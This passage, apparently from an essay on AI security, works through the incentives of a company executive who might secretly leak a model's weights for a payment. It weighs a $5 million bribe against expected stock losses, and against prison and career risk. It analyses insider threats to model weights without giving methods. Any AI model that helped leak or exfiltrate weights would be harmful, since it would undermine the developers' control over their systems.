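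Finally, managers make the decision, and they bear only a small part of the company's losses. Suppose an executive owns $20 million of the host's stock. A 1.3% fall would cost that executive $260,000, and with a 15% chance of exposure the expected loss is $39,000. A secret payment of $5 million would far exceed that expected loss, even if the deal were very bad for the other shareholders.

But an executive who leaked the weights would also risk their career and up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets. Someone who already earns millions a year might refuse to take that risk however much they were offered, even if the company would profit from the leak.
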